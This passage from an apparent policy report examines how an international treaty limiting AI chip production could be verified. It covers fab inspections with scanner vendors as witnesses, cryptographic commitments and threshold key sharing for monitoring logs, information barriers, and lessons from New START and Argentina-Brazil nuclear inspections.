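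A chip treaty could adopt all of UNMOVIC's staffing rules and still leave an opening for spies. The spies in the camera story were the people who maintained the equipment, and on an accompanied visit the vendor's engineer would do that work. She would not be an employee of the treaty body, and she might work for a company that answers to Washington. An inspector standing beside her could see her replace a circuit board but could not tell whether the new one had a transmitter on it. The host would probably want to pick at random from several spare boards, one to install and another to take apart.

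UNMOVIC's rules also limited its expertise. Many of the people who knew Iraq's weapons programmes best had worked for UNSCOM, and the new commission employed few of them. A treaty body that refused to hire anyone with ties to a vendor or a government would also struggle to find people who understood scanners, and would depend more on the vendor's engineer.

### Secrets of the fab and the vendor

Inspectors in a fab could learn things that have nothing to do with compliance. The usual answer is managed access, which Baldwin's *A Systematic Approach for Implementing Managed Access at Sensitive Nuclear Facilities* describes as measures that protect sensitive information while still allowing an inspection. Baldwin warns that hosts tend to plan these measures defensively and underestimate how long preparation takes.

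The Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, among other things, as long as the IAEA can still get credible assurance that nothing undeclared is present. The version with the European Community's member states (Centre for International Law, *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement*, 1998) also requires the agency to take every precaution to protect industrial and technological secrets. Under the agency's older template, a state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and have inspectors read them there.

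The Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific. During a challenge inspection, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover equipment and displays;
- log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether relevant chemicals are present;
- have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter, instead of opening them all.

If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the question another way. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a serious dispute.

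Most managed-access measures would suit a fab. The fab's manager could cover neighbouring machines, remove paperwork that named customers, and hide every field on the scanner's screen except the agreed ones. The treaty would have to list what had to stay visible, such as serial numbers, seals and counters, or each host would decide for itself. According to NTI (2021), the United States' own Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets Washington decide when and where managed access applies. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the loss to the nuclear regime is small. If Washington and Beijing both kept these rights in a chip treaty, each could hide the fabs that most concerned the other.

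Accompanied visits would also raise a problem that managed access was not designed for, because the host would want to protect the fab's production methods and the vendor would want to protect the inside of the scanner. Baker mentions inspecting chipmaking machines directly to check how they are built, but warns that this might disrupt production and raise stronger concerns about secrecy. A Chinese inspector looking inside an open scanner in Taiwan might see technology that Dutch or American law forbids ASML to share with him.

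The inspector could step back while the engineer had the machine open, but the engineer could then alter something unobserved. A better compromise might be for the vendor to show a few approved inspectors from the treaty body a reference scanner at its own factory, so that they could learn what the relevant parts should look like. They would then need to see only those parts in the fab.

Inspectors would also remember what they saw. Someone who had visited TSMC, Samsung and SMIC in one year could compare their progress better than almost anybody in the industry. The chemical inspectorate's staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave, and a chip treaty could add a ban on working for a fab or a vendor during that time. That would make it harder to recruit mid-career engineers.

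### When the vendor stops coming

Inspectors can accompany vendor engineers only if those engineers still visit the fab. American vendors have already withdrawn from advanced Chinese fabs, and the MATCH Act could force ASML to do the same. A fab might also choose to do without vendor engineers by training its own staff to maintain its scanners or hiring a local company that buys second-hand parts.

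A fall in service requests might be a warning sign, but an ambiguous one. A fab might stop calling ASML because it was hiding something, had found a cheaper provider, or was no longer allowed to buy the parts. If the treaty treated every cancelled service contract as suspicious, it would in effect force Chinese fabs to remain customers of a Western company, which China would be very unlikely to accept.

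Inspectors could continue without the vendor. The IAEA inspects reactors without bringing the manufacturer along, and relies on the operator's staff for any help it needs. Similarly, a fab's own technicians could open the log while the inspectors watched. The treaty body would keep almost everything in the middle column of the table but lose much of the right-hand column. It could tell that a scanner was still in place and drawing power, but would have trouble recognising a reset counter or a home-made replacement part. The longer the fab maintained the scanner itself, the less the machine would match the vendor's manual.

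The treaty body would also need another way to learn about new machines. States that accept the Additional Protocol must declare their manufacture and export of nuclear-related equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, and the IAEA can visit places that make or import it. A similar rule for scanners would cover Chinese manufacturers as well as ASML and Nikon, and would make governments responsible for reporting.

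The treaty body would get the most from accompanied visits if it made them early. While ASML's engineers still had access, inspectors could record each scanner's numbered parts, save its settings and first counter reading, and attach the seals. If the vendor later left, the next inspectors could compare the machine with a trustworthy record, which they could not reconstruct from the fab's own files.

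## Monitoring data held jointly by the parties

After inspectors copy a scanner's log, the parties could hold the copy jointly, so that no single party could alter it, withhold it or, in some designs, read it. If the vendor kept the copy instead, its home government might be able to compel disclosure. A fab could edit a copy it kept, and if the treaty body kept it, every party would have to trust that body's staff and computers.

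They could do this in three ways:

- open sharing, in which every party receives the same raw data at the same time;
- locked data, which nobody can read until several parties agree to open it;
- answers only, in which the parties agree on a question, such as whether a fab exceeded its limit, and learn the answer without seeing the data behind it.

Open sharing has long been used to monitor nuclear tests. The mathematics behind the other two methods is well understood, but no arms-control treaty appears to depend on either.

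### Open sharing in the test-ban system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna coordinates a worldwide network of seismometers, underwater microphones and other instruments that would detect a nuclear explosion. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, more than 300 facilities supply measurements, which the centre sends to member states in both raw and analysed form. The organisation says the data belong to the states, which make the final judgement about any suspicious event.

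The network already operates provisionally, though the treaty is not in force, and the CTBTO had 340 staff from 92 countries (CTBTO, 2025). The parties to a chip treaty could likewise test a data system before ratifying it. During that period, however, a host could stop sending data without breaking a binding promise, as Russia did in 2019.

Signatories to the nuclear test-ban treaty have equal access to its monitoring data, but some are less able to use it. The treaty's organisation runs a programme to make sure that all 187 can retrieve and analyse the measurements (CTBTO, 2026). The United States and China could read a chip treaty's scanner logs themselves, but a smaller member would probably rely on the treaty body's summary.

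A state that receives a seismogram from a rival's territory also needs to know that nobody changed it on the way, so the stations sign their data. A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that stays at the station and a public key that anyone may have. The station uses the private key to compute a signature for each batch of readings. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the readings, and the check fails if even one digit has changed. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended this method for monitoring with many members. An older method uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so any state that could check a reading could also have forged it.

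Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a set of slides from an American weapons laboratory, describes the precautions. A security token at the station generates the keys for signing data, and commands sent to the station must also be signed. The equipment sits behind a lock with an intrusion switch. If a signature fails, the data centre ignores those data when it looks for explosions. Analysts also compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, a host state must let the treaty organisation's staff check the equipment and communication links.

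Comparing data between seismic stations can expose tampering because many instruments in different countries record a large explosion. A host that doctored its own seismogram would have to explain why it differed from the others. A lithography scanner, by contrast, leaves most of its traces inside one building that the host controls, so there is little outside data to compare with the host's.

Scanner logs are also far more sensitive than records of ground tremors. Open sharing would give all parties equal access, but it would not stop them from using the data for other purposes. The parties could reduce that risk by sharing very little, perhaps only each scanner's location and whether it ran that month. For anything more detailed, China would probably want a system that kept the log closed.

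### Committing to a log without showing it

A fab can commit to a log's contents before anyone else reads it by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct a different file with the same string.

At midnight each day, the fab could send every party a hash of that day's log. Cryptographers call this hash a commitment. If the fab produces the log a year later, anyone can hash it again and compare the two hashes.

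A commitment can still reveal the log if the log has few possible values. A scanner that can expose at most 6,000 wafers a day has only 6,001 possible daily counts, so if the log held only the count, a rival could hash every possible count and see which one matched. To prevent this, the fab would add a long random number to the log before hashing it, and reveal that number only with the log.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that inspectors can open a small sample of the committed files and leave the rest closed. If a fab had falsified 30 of its 360 daily logs and inspectors opened 24 at random, they would have about an 88% chance of opening at least one false log. They would need other evidence about that day to recognise the log as false.

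However, a commitment can't force the fab to reveal the file. A fab that wanted to hide one day's log could claim that a disk had failed, and no one could recover the log from the string alone.

### Locking the data with shared keys

A sensor on the scanner could prevent such losses by encrypting each log as it was made and sending every party a copy. The copies would be unreadable without a key, and no single party could destroy them all. They would also preserve a disputed log while the fab kept running.

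The parties would then have to decide who holds the key. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, splits a key into pieces called shares. A chosen number of shares is enough to recover the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

For a small example, let the key be 13, and let China, the United States and the treaty body hold one share each. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so 18 becomes 1. The sensor picks a random number, here 5, and calculates the shares from

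$$f(x) = 13 + 5x \pmod{17}$$

| Holder | $x$ | $13 + 5x$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 23 | 6 |
| Treaty body | 3 | 28 | 11 |

The shares lie on a straight line whose values wrap round at 17, and the key is the line's value at $x = 0$. Any two shares determine the line. China and the United States find that the value rises by 5 between their shares, so they go back one step from China's share and get $1 - 5 = -4$, which is 13 modulo 17. The United States and the treaty body find the same rise and go back two steps from the United States' share, which gives $6 - 10 = -4$ again. China and the treaty body find a rise of 10 over two steps, or 5 a step, and also get 13.

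China can learn nothing about the key from its own share, because each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one random number. For example, the key could be 0 if the random number was 1, or 13 if the random number was 5. A real key would have nearly 80 digits, so nobody could find it by trying every possible key.

A holder might also submit a false share. If China gave 2 instead of 1, it and the United States would calculate a key of 15, and the log would not open. By comparing shares, all three holders could see that the shares did not lie on one line, but not which one was false. If the sensor signed each share when it made it, the holders could identify the false one.

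### Two of three, or all three

Under the two-of-three rule in the example, any two holders can overrule the third. The United States and the treaty body could open a Chinese fab's log over China's objection, and China and the treaty body could open an Arizona fab's log over the United States' objection. If Beijing suspected that the treaty body favored Washington, the rule would do little to reassure it.

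The parties could instead require all three shares. A simple way is to choose shares that add up to the key, such as 4, 10 and 16, which sum to 30, or 13 modulo 17. Any two of these shares reveal nothing about the key. But each holder then has a veto, and a host that had broken the treaty would have the most reason to use it. Harack and colleagues see the same problem in systems that would need several parties' consent to license the use of AI chips. They add that every place where someone keeps an essential key becomes a security risk.

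Another design would make the treaty body's consent necessary but not sufficient. The treaty body would hold one half of the key, and China and the United States would each hold a copy of the other half.

| Rule | Who can open a log | Who can block it alone | If one holder loses its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | Any two holders | Nobody | The other two can still open it |
| Three of three | All three together | Each holder | Nobody can ever open it |
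| Treaty body plus one | The treaty body with either state | The treaty body | Nobody can open it if the treaty body's half is gone |

All of these rules still require a neutral treaty body. Under a two-of-three rule, that body has the deciding vote whenever Washington and Beijing disagree. The parties could dilute its vote by requiring, say, four of seven shares and giving some to countries without advanced fabs. Under a three-of-three rule, counting a refusal against the party that refuses would give each party a reason not to use its veto.

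Two holders could also combine their shares in secret, and the mathematics gives the third no way to detect it. Whoever creates a key also knows it, so if ASML's software created the keys on ASML's computers, the company could open every log by itself, and sharing the keys among the parties would not prevent this. The sensor should therefore generate each key, send out the shares and erase the original.

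Once a log is unlocked, its readers can copy it and use it for any purpose. Locking would therefore suit evidence that the parties hoped never to need, such as detailed logs kept in case of a dispute. For routine checks, they would want a way to get an answer without unlocking any data.

### Computing on data that nobody sees

The parties can use shares to do some calculations on hidden numbers. Suppose 13 is now one fab's weekly output in thousands of wafers, and a second fab's is 2. The second fab's sensor splits its figure into shares using $g(x) = 2 + 3x$, again modulo 17.

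| Holder | Share from fab A | Share from fab B | Sum modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| United States | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Treaty body | 11 | 11 | 5 |

Each holder announces only its sum. China's 6 and the American 14 differ by 8, and one step back from 6 gives $-2$, or 15 modulo 17. The parties have learned that the fabs together produced 15 thousand wafers, without any of them seeing either fab's figure. (This works here because the total is below 17. A real system would use a much larger modulus.)

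Secure multiparty computation, a field of cryptography, also has methods for testing whether the total exceeds a limit, though the holders have to exchange more messages. These methods need no trusted computer, but two holders who secretly pooled their original shares could recover each fab's output.

Answers to questions about the monitoring data can reveal too much. If a party may ask whether a scanner exposed more than 3,000 wafers, then more than 4,500, and so on, 13 yes-or-no answers are enough to find any count between 0 and 6,000. If a party learns the combined output of two fabs and owns one of them, it can subtract its own output to get the other's. A treaty would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

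### A data centre that both sides have checked

Harack and colleagues propose protecting the calculation physically as well, in what they call a neutral mutually verified data centre. The rival states would build, inspect and guard it together, preferably in a country aligned with neither. Nothing would go in or out without both sides' agreement. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without the other's consent if someone attacked the building.

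The proposal is for checking rules about how states train and use AI. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The inspected state runs its AI work in its own data centre, where equipment that both sides have examined produces commitments to the data and code involved.
2. The state sends the actual data, encrypted, to the neutral centre.
3. Computers there check the data against the commitments and run the inspecting state's tests.
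4. Both states learn the results, and the centre deletes the data.

The inspecting state could keep parts of its tests secret so the inspected state couldn't prepare for them. The inspected state might then worry that the inspector would use a hidden test to smuggle out its data. Harack and colleagues suggest that further private tests could examine the hidden parts. This helps, but somebody must then trust those tests.

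Human assessors could handle cases the software could not resolve. They would see selected data and send out only a yes or no for each judgement. Harack and colleagues note that a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, so they suggest barring assessors from government or AI-company jobs for some years afterwards. At the extreme, assessors might live in isolation for years, but Harack and colleagues think this is mostly unworkable.

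Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start at once, but say that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution and that mutual inspection would make them harder to solve. They treat the feasibility of such centres as a major open question for AI verification. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues also call for small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure. They warn that many of the technologies their verification schemes need have not been built or have not been seriously tested against attack.

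Processing scanner logs would take much less computing power than training AI. If 300 scanners each exposed 6,000 wafers a day, they would produce 1.8 million wafer records a day, which an ordinary office computer could process. The parties could therefore use slow, simple machines with older chips that both sides could examine or even manufacture together. The facility would be closer to a locked room than a data centre, though it would still need guards, inspections and a host country.

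### True records of false readings

These methods protect a record only after a machine has made it. If a scanner exposes 4,000 wafers but its software records 400, the sensor will sign, hash and encrypt that number and share the key. Every party can later prove that nobody altered the number. The data centre will compare 400 with the limit and report that the fab complied.

The parties need a reason to trust the instrument itself, and having an inspector present when the engineer copies the log does not give them one. Nuclear laboratories have worked on this problem for decades.

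In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) use "authentication" for giving the inspecting side confidence that the equipment's reports are accurate, and "certification" for giving the host confidence that it reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. They say that either is fairly easy alone, but doing both is difficult because both sides typically want to be the last to examine the equipment. The host wants to make sure that the inspectors haven't added a transmitter, but once the host has had the device to itself, the inspectors can't be sure that its reports are still accurate.

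### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to solve this problem for plutonium from nuclear weapons, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments wanted IAEA inspectors to confirm what was in a sealed container without learning anything about weapon design. Shea recounts in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for a way to measure the plutonium without any risk of revealing secrets, but found none.

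They settled on an information barrier, a system that takes a secret measurement, compares it with agreed thresholds and shows inspectors only pass or fail. It measured gamma rays and neutrons to check whether plutonium was present, whether it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons material does, and whether its mass was above an agreed minimum. This is an early answers-only arrangement that used a physical box instead of cryptography.

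The project's experts built and demonstrated prototype equipment, and in 2002 their working group reported finding no technical obstacle to IAEA verification. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, blames the project's end largely on the new governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin. Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the project's model agreement could still be a basis for future ones.

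The claim about technical obstacles deserves some caution because the parties had not settled how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment. If the agency built it, the states' security review might take as long as 18 months. The preferred alternative was for the states to build several copies, let the agency take one away to examine, and seal the rest. The parties also had not decided what would happen after an anomaly. A "fail" might mean cheating, a broken detector or a badly placed container, and inspectors who saw only that result would have trouble telling which.

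The pass marks also did not show that an object was a warhead or part of one, because the states had chosen not to have the system establish this. A container could therefore pass every test without any cheating and still leave the inspectors unsure what the plutonium had come from. Questions about scanners would need to be chosen with similar care, since a scanner can stay below its wafer limit while making only AI chips.

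### The UK-Norway experiments

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, helped design the equipment. This mattered because a country without nuclear weapons might not trust a barrier that weapons scientists had designed among themselves. They agreed a joint design and each built a prototype.

According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the resulting device was light, battery-powered and fairly cheap, with electronics made from standard commercial parts. It checked the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. In autumn 2012 the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present. The team then improved the analysis and tested the new version on reference samples in 2014.

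By 2015 the device could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the team was still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field, where nobody could look inside to check it. The developers published their algorithm, which allowed people outside the project to examine it. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) later studied how robust and sensitive the algorithm was in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*.

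A practice inspection in 2010 exposed a different weakness. British staff played the hosts and Norwegians the inspectors at a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. For security reasons, the hosts would not explain how the containers were built or supply plans of the building. The inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals would hold, and they worried that the hosts might feed the radiation detector a false signal. They left without a suitable inspection plan. Because their doubts were about the detector's surroundings, even a perfect detector would not have helped them much.

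### Choosing the instrument at random

MacArthur and colleagues, at Los Alamos, suggest a way to avoid the argument over who examines the equipment last. The two sides design it together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspecting side then picks one at random for use and takes home at least one other, which it can dismantle. Both sides test the chosen copy together before using it.

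Suppose there are ten copies and the inspectors take one home. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors will find out, assuming their examination is good enough. The host's best strategy is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that a rigged copy goes into use while a clean one goes home. If the inspectors take three home, the host does best by rigging two, and its chance falls to about 13%.

MacArthur and colleagues also want no "black boxes", parts that one side supplied and the other doesn't fully understand. They favour simple equipment with complete documentation and as few functions as possible. But they acknowledge that an American-Russian project had only partly demonstrated joint development, that the practicalities of random selection were poorly understood, and that they knew of no comprehensive study of on-site testing. They also assume that both parties want the agreement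 to succeed. Scher and Thiergart would not accept that assumption, because they imagine a cheat who spends billions of dollars.

### A sensor with the vendor's software

A scanner's own exposure counter already records what a chip treaty monitor would need, but the vendor wrote its software, and neither side would know how it works. Washington might fear that the software undercounted exposures to protect a customer, and Beijing might fear that it sent extra information to the vendor in Veldhoven. Signing the counter's output would not address either fear, because the vendor's software would still determine what was signed.

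The vendor could show both governments its source code. Harack and colleagues mention that Microsoft and Huawei already let governments inspect sensitive code in tightly controlled rooms. ASML would be more reluctant, since its code might help a competitor build a scanner. It could reduce the risk by separating the counter from the rest of the software and disclosing only the counter's code.

Even then, the code in the reading room might differ from the code running on the scanner. Experts from both sides would have to compile the source code themselves, hash the resulting program, and compare that hash with one taken from the program installed on the scanner. The scanner shouldn't calculate its own hash, because rigged software could display the expected one. Every software update would require another check. If these reviews were as slow as the Trilateral Initiative feared, fabs would wait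 18 months for routine software fixes.

Tests are easier in a fab than in a weapons store, because an inspector can run a known number of blank wafers through the scanner and check that the counter records the same number. But software can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. Researchers had noticed the problem by fitting their own instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

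A treaty body could take the same approach and put its own sensor on the outside of the scanner. The sensor could permanently include the inspector's power meter and a light beam that counts wafers going in and out. The parties could design the sensor together from standard parts, publish its software, make ten copies and choose among them at random. The sensor would sign its own readings and create the keys for the locked logs. It would have no connection to the vendor and could not receive commands from it.

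The vendor would still be useful in the design. Its engineers know where wafers enter, how much power an idle scanner draws, and which hatches a fab might use to slip wafers past the beam. The parties could check most of that advice by experiment on a reference machine, without trusting the vendor's program.

An outside sensor would record less than the scanner's own counter. It could not distinguish a wafer with one exposure field from one with a hundred, and a fab could distort its readings by running blanks or moving the beam. The treaty body would therefore also want the vendor's log to compare with the sensor's count. If the sensor had counted 4,000 wafers and the log showed 400, the parties would know that something was wrong, but not whether the sensor, the fab or the vendor was at fault. They would need to agree beforehand who could open the detailed logs, who could examine the scanner,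 and whether the scanner could keep running in the meantime.

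## Mutual inspection with the vendor as one witness

A treaty might not need a neutral monitor. The United States and China could send their own officials into each other's fabs, so each government would rely on people it already trusted. An American inspector in Shanghai would be biased, but she would have good reason to search thoroughly. Under Kydd's model, Washington could therefore be reassured if she found nothing. Chinese inspectors in Arizona could reassure Beijing in the same way.

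Each government would then weigh the vendor's records as evidence. Courts regularly hear from a defendant's brother or business partner and take the relationship into account, and governments could treat ASML the same way.

The drawback is that there is no neutral arbiter. If American inspectors report a violation and China denies it, the treaty's other members have to decide whom to believe. Two pairs of rivals have tried mutual inspection of nuclear sites, with very different results.

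### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that ten of these could be at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones.

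The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice of a visit but named the site only after its team had landed. The host then had 24 hours to get the inspectors there. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, counted its warheads and compared the number with the host's declaration. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If more than half of the base's missiles were away, the team could pick another base or go home without using up an inspection. The host could reject an inspector only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal charge, whereas IAEA rules let a state reject inspectors more freely.

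Most of the information under New START came from the parties themselves. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in an international law journal, reports that by February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications about their forces and carried out 328 inspections. The inspections were spot checks on declarations. Both countries also had satellites, and each had promised not to obstruct the other's.

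The two countries could accept this partly because they had similar arsenals, so each learned about as much as it gave away. Baker points out that they also had practice, having inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before allowing inspections of long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. He found no known major failure in the inspection systems of New START and its two main predecessors, though a successful deception would not be known.

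Both sides agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States announced it would resume them, and Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection under a clause meant for temporary problems at particular places. Russia complained that Western visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The United States replied that the Russians had visas and could take commercial flights (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own data and notifications as countermeasures.

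New START inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The parties had inspected each other for about nine of its fifteen years. Reciprocity had made the inspections acceptable, but it also gave each side a reason to stop allowing them when it thought the other had stopped. A chip treaty could break down over a similar visa dispute.

After the New START inspections ended, American officials could no longer count the warheads on a Russian missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. The United States could tolerate that uncertainty because a few extra warheads make little difference to an arsenal of 1,550. Mutual inspection of fabs would have to catch much smaller violations than New START did, since a few hidden EUV scanners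 could make millions of AI chips a year.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites for 35 years. They had been rivals, each with a uranium enrichment programme that worried the other. In 1987 Brazil's president visited Argentina's enrichment plant, and Argentina's president visited Brazil's the following year. Asan Institute's *Transparency and Confidence Building in a Nuclear Weapons Free Zone* traces the later inspections to such reciprocal visits and to the presidents' joint declarations.

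A participant quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* recalls that the two governments first planned to have each country's nuclear commission inspect the other country, without creating a new organisation. They exchanged lists of facilities and nuclear material in January 1991 and began inspections before signing a formal agreement. The agreement they signed that July set up a joint agency called ABACC.

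ABACC still sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil, and says it does so to keep the results impartial. It has about 50 inspectors from each country, who are not permanent employees. Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Three Decades of ABACC*, describe how the agency's permanent staff then review each inspection report. If the staff can't resolve a discrepancy, it goes to a commission with equal numbers of members from each government. ABACC reports that it made 119 inspections in 2025 and had 75 facilities under its safeguards.

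The IAEA also inspects both countries, under an agreement that came into force in 1994. It makes its own measurements and checks ABACC's findings. This protects outsiders in case the two neighbours agree to overlook each other's violations.

Gonzalez and colleagues, who work for ABACC, call the model a success. It has lasted, but neither country is known to have cheated, so nobody has seen how the agency would handle a serious violation. The arrangement also began when relations were improving. Both countries had recently returned to civilian rule, neither had nuclear weapons, and both wanted to convince other countries that their programmes were peaceful.

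### Washington, Beijing and the vendors' home states

The United States and China share little of this. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* finds that China has barely any nuclear risk-reduction agreements with the United States. The two countries held arms-control talks in November 2023, but China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials also argue that the countries with much larger arsenals should cut theirs first. They could make a similar argument about AI chips.

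On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) noted that by December Washington was still not negotiating arms control with Beijing or Moscow. Following the example of Argentina and Brazil, the United States and China could start small by each showing the other one fab before they negotiate any limits.

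Reciprocal access would also be less equal than it was under New START. Chinese inspectors in an Arizona fab could see how a plant with EUV scanners is laid out and run, which China has no other lawful way to learn. American inspectors in Shanghai would mostly see older machines, though they might learn how SMIC gets around export controls. Managed access could reduce this imbalance if the host screened off everything on a scanner except its serial number and the opening where wafers enter.

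New START's quota of 18 inspections a year would be enough to visit every fab if 300 scanners were spread across 15 fabs of 20 each. But if inspectors examined only one scanner per visit, as they examined one missile under the treaty, they would have a 5% chance of choosing the single altered machine among 20, so they would need to check every scanner in the fab each time.

The treaty would also have to cover fabs outside the two countries. Otherwise, China would be opening its plants to inspection while American companies bought their chips from uninspected plants in Taiwan and South Korea. Beijing claims Taiwan, so Taiwan's government would be very reluctant to admit Chinese officials to TSMC. It would find international inspectors easier to accept. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades, although the agency does not recognise Taiwan as a state.

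The Netherlands and Japan would have to let foreign inspectors into the factories that make scanners. The Netherlands and four other European countries accepted something similar when the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, agreeing to let Soviet inspectors visit American missile bases on their territory. But those countries were allies hosting American weapons, whereas the Dutch would be opening one of their most valuable companies to Chinese officials. They might reasonably ask for inspection rights of their own and a say in how the treaty worked.

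### The vendor as declarant

A vendor could contribute to such a treaty by declaring what it had shipped and to whom, and leaving inspectors to check. It would not have to judge anyone's compliance.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol already works this way for nuclear equipment. A supplier state reports each export of listed items within 60 days of the end of the quarter, giving the item's identity, quantity, export date and intended place of use. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the details, and that state has 60 days to reply.

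ASML would give the Dutch government the model, serial number and destination of each scanner. The Dutch government would check these details against its export licences and then send the details to the treaty body, which would ask China to confirm that the scanner had arrived.

| Dutch declaration | Chinese reply | What inspectors would do |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment | Received | Check the serial number at the fab |
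| Shipment | Not received | Trace the freight and question any reseller |
| None | Received | Check ASML's factory records and the licence file |
| None | None | Search for the machine without any paper trail |

ASML's count of its EUV scanners could become a declaration of this kind if the Dutch government submitted it and inspectors checked it. China might also find declarations easier to accept than inspections. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that China has refused to join new agreements on announcing missile launches, but voluntarily told the United States and others about two tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026.

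The nuclear timetable would be slow for scanners. If one left the factory on 2 January, the Dutch government could wait until 30 May to declare it. If the treaty body queried the shipment that day, China could wait until 29 July to answer, almost seven months after the machine left. New START, by contrast, required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it.

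Export declarations would miss a scanner built in Shanghai for a fab in Shanghai, because it never crosses a border. Article III of New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, avoided such a gap by counting an intercontinental missile from the moment it first left a production facility. Counting scanners from the moment they first leave the factory would close the gap in export declarations.

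Inspectors would still need to check that the declarations were complete, since ASML and the Dutch government could both leave out the same machine. The inspectors could check shipments at the factory gate. Under earlier missile treaties, American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk plant from 1988 to 2009 and checked what came out, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same for a time at a plant in Utah. ASML ships only a few hundred scanners a year, so a small team at Veldhoven could keep up. Resold machines would be harder to follow, and each owner would have to declare any later move.

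A vendor in this role would not need to pass the four tests of neutrality, because nobody would have to take its word for anything. The drawback is that a declaration does not show how the machine has been used since.

### Two witnesses and one log

To learn about use, the treaty body would want more than one witness. Suppose an ASML engineer and an inspector each miss 40% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same violation is

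$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

If two witnesses each miss 40% of violations, and their misses are independent, together they would miss 16%. But if both base their reports on the same ASML log, and someone has altered it, both will be wrong. At worst, they miss exactly the same violations, and the pair still misses 40%.

Real cases would probably fall in between. Suppose there are 100 violations, and a fab has hidden 30 of them by altering the log. Both witnesses miss those 30. Each also misses 10 of the other 70 for unrelated reasons, for a total of 40. By chance, they would both miss only one or two of those 70, so together they would miss about 31. The second witness would catch only about nine violations that the first missed, compared with 24 if their misses were fully independent.

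The second witness should use different evidence from the vendor's, such as power meter readings, a count of wafers at the scanner's entrance, or the fab's purchases of light-sensitive film. This matters more than her nationality, because an American and a Chinese inspector who read the same altered log would both be misled.

Gonzalez and colleagues explain that ABACC and the IAEA have to reach independent conclusions while avoiding unnecessary duplication. These aims can conflict. If the two agencies share one camera, they halve the cost, but a fault in it can mislead them both.

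Extra witnesses also raise more false alarms. If two witnesses each wrongly accused 2% of compliant fabs, and either accusation was enough to start an investigation, nearly 4% of compliant fabs would face one.

### Pairing vendors with opposed loyalties

The treaty body could also choose two witnesses with opposing biases. In a Chinese fab, ASML might work alongside Naura, a state-backed Beijing company that makes etching and deposition tools. Each would report separately, using data from its own machines. The United States might press ASML to accuse the fab, and China might press Naura to clear it.

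Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 sites hide an undeclared scanner. ASML flags 80% of those and 30% of the compliant sites, while Naura flags only 20% and 2%. If they make their mistakes independently, the reports would divide up like this:

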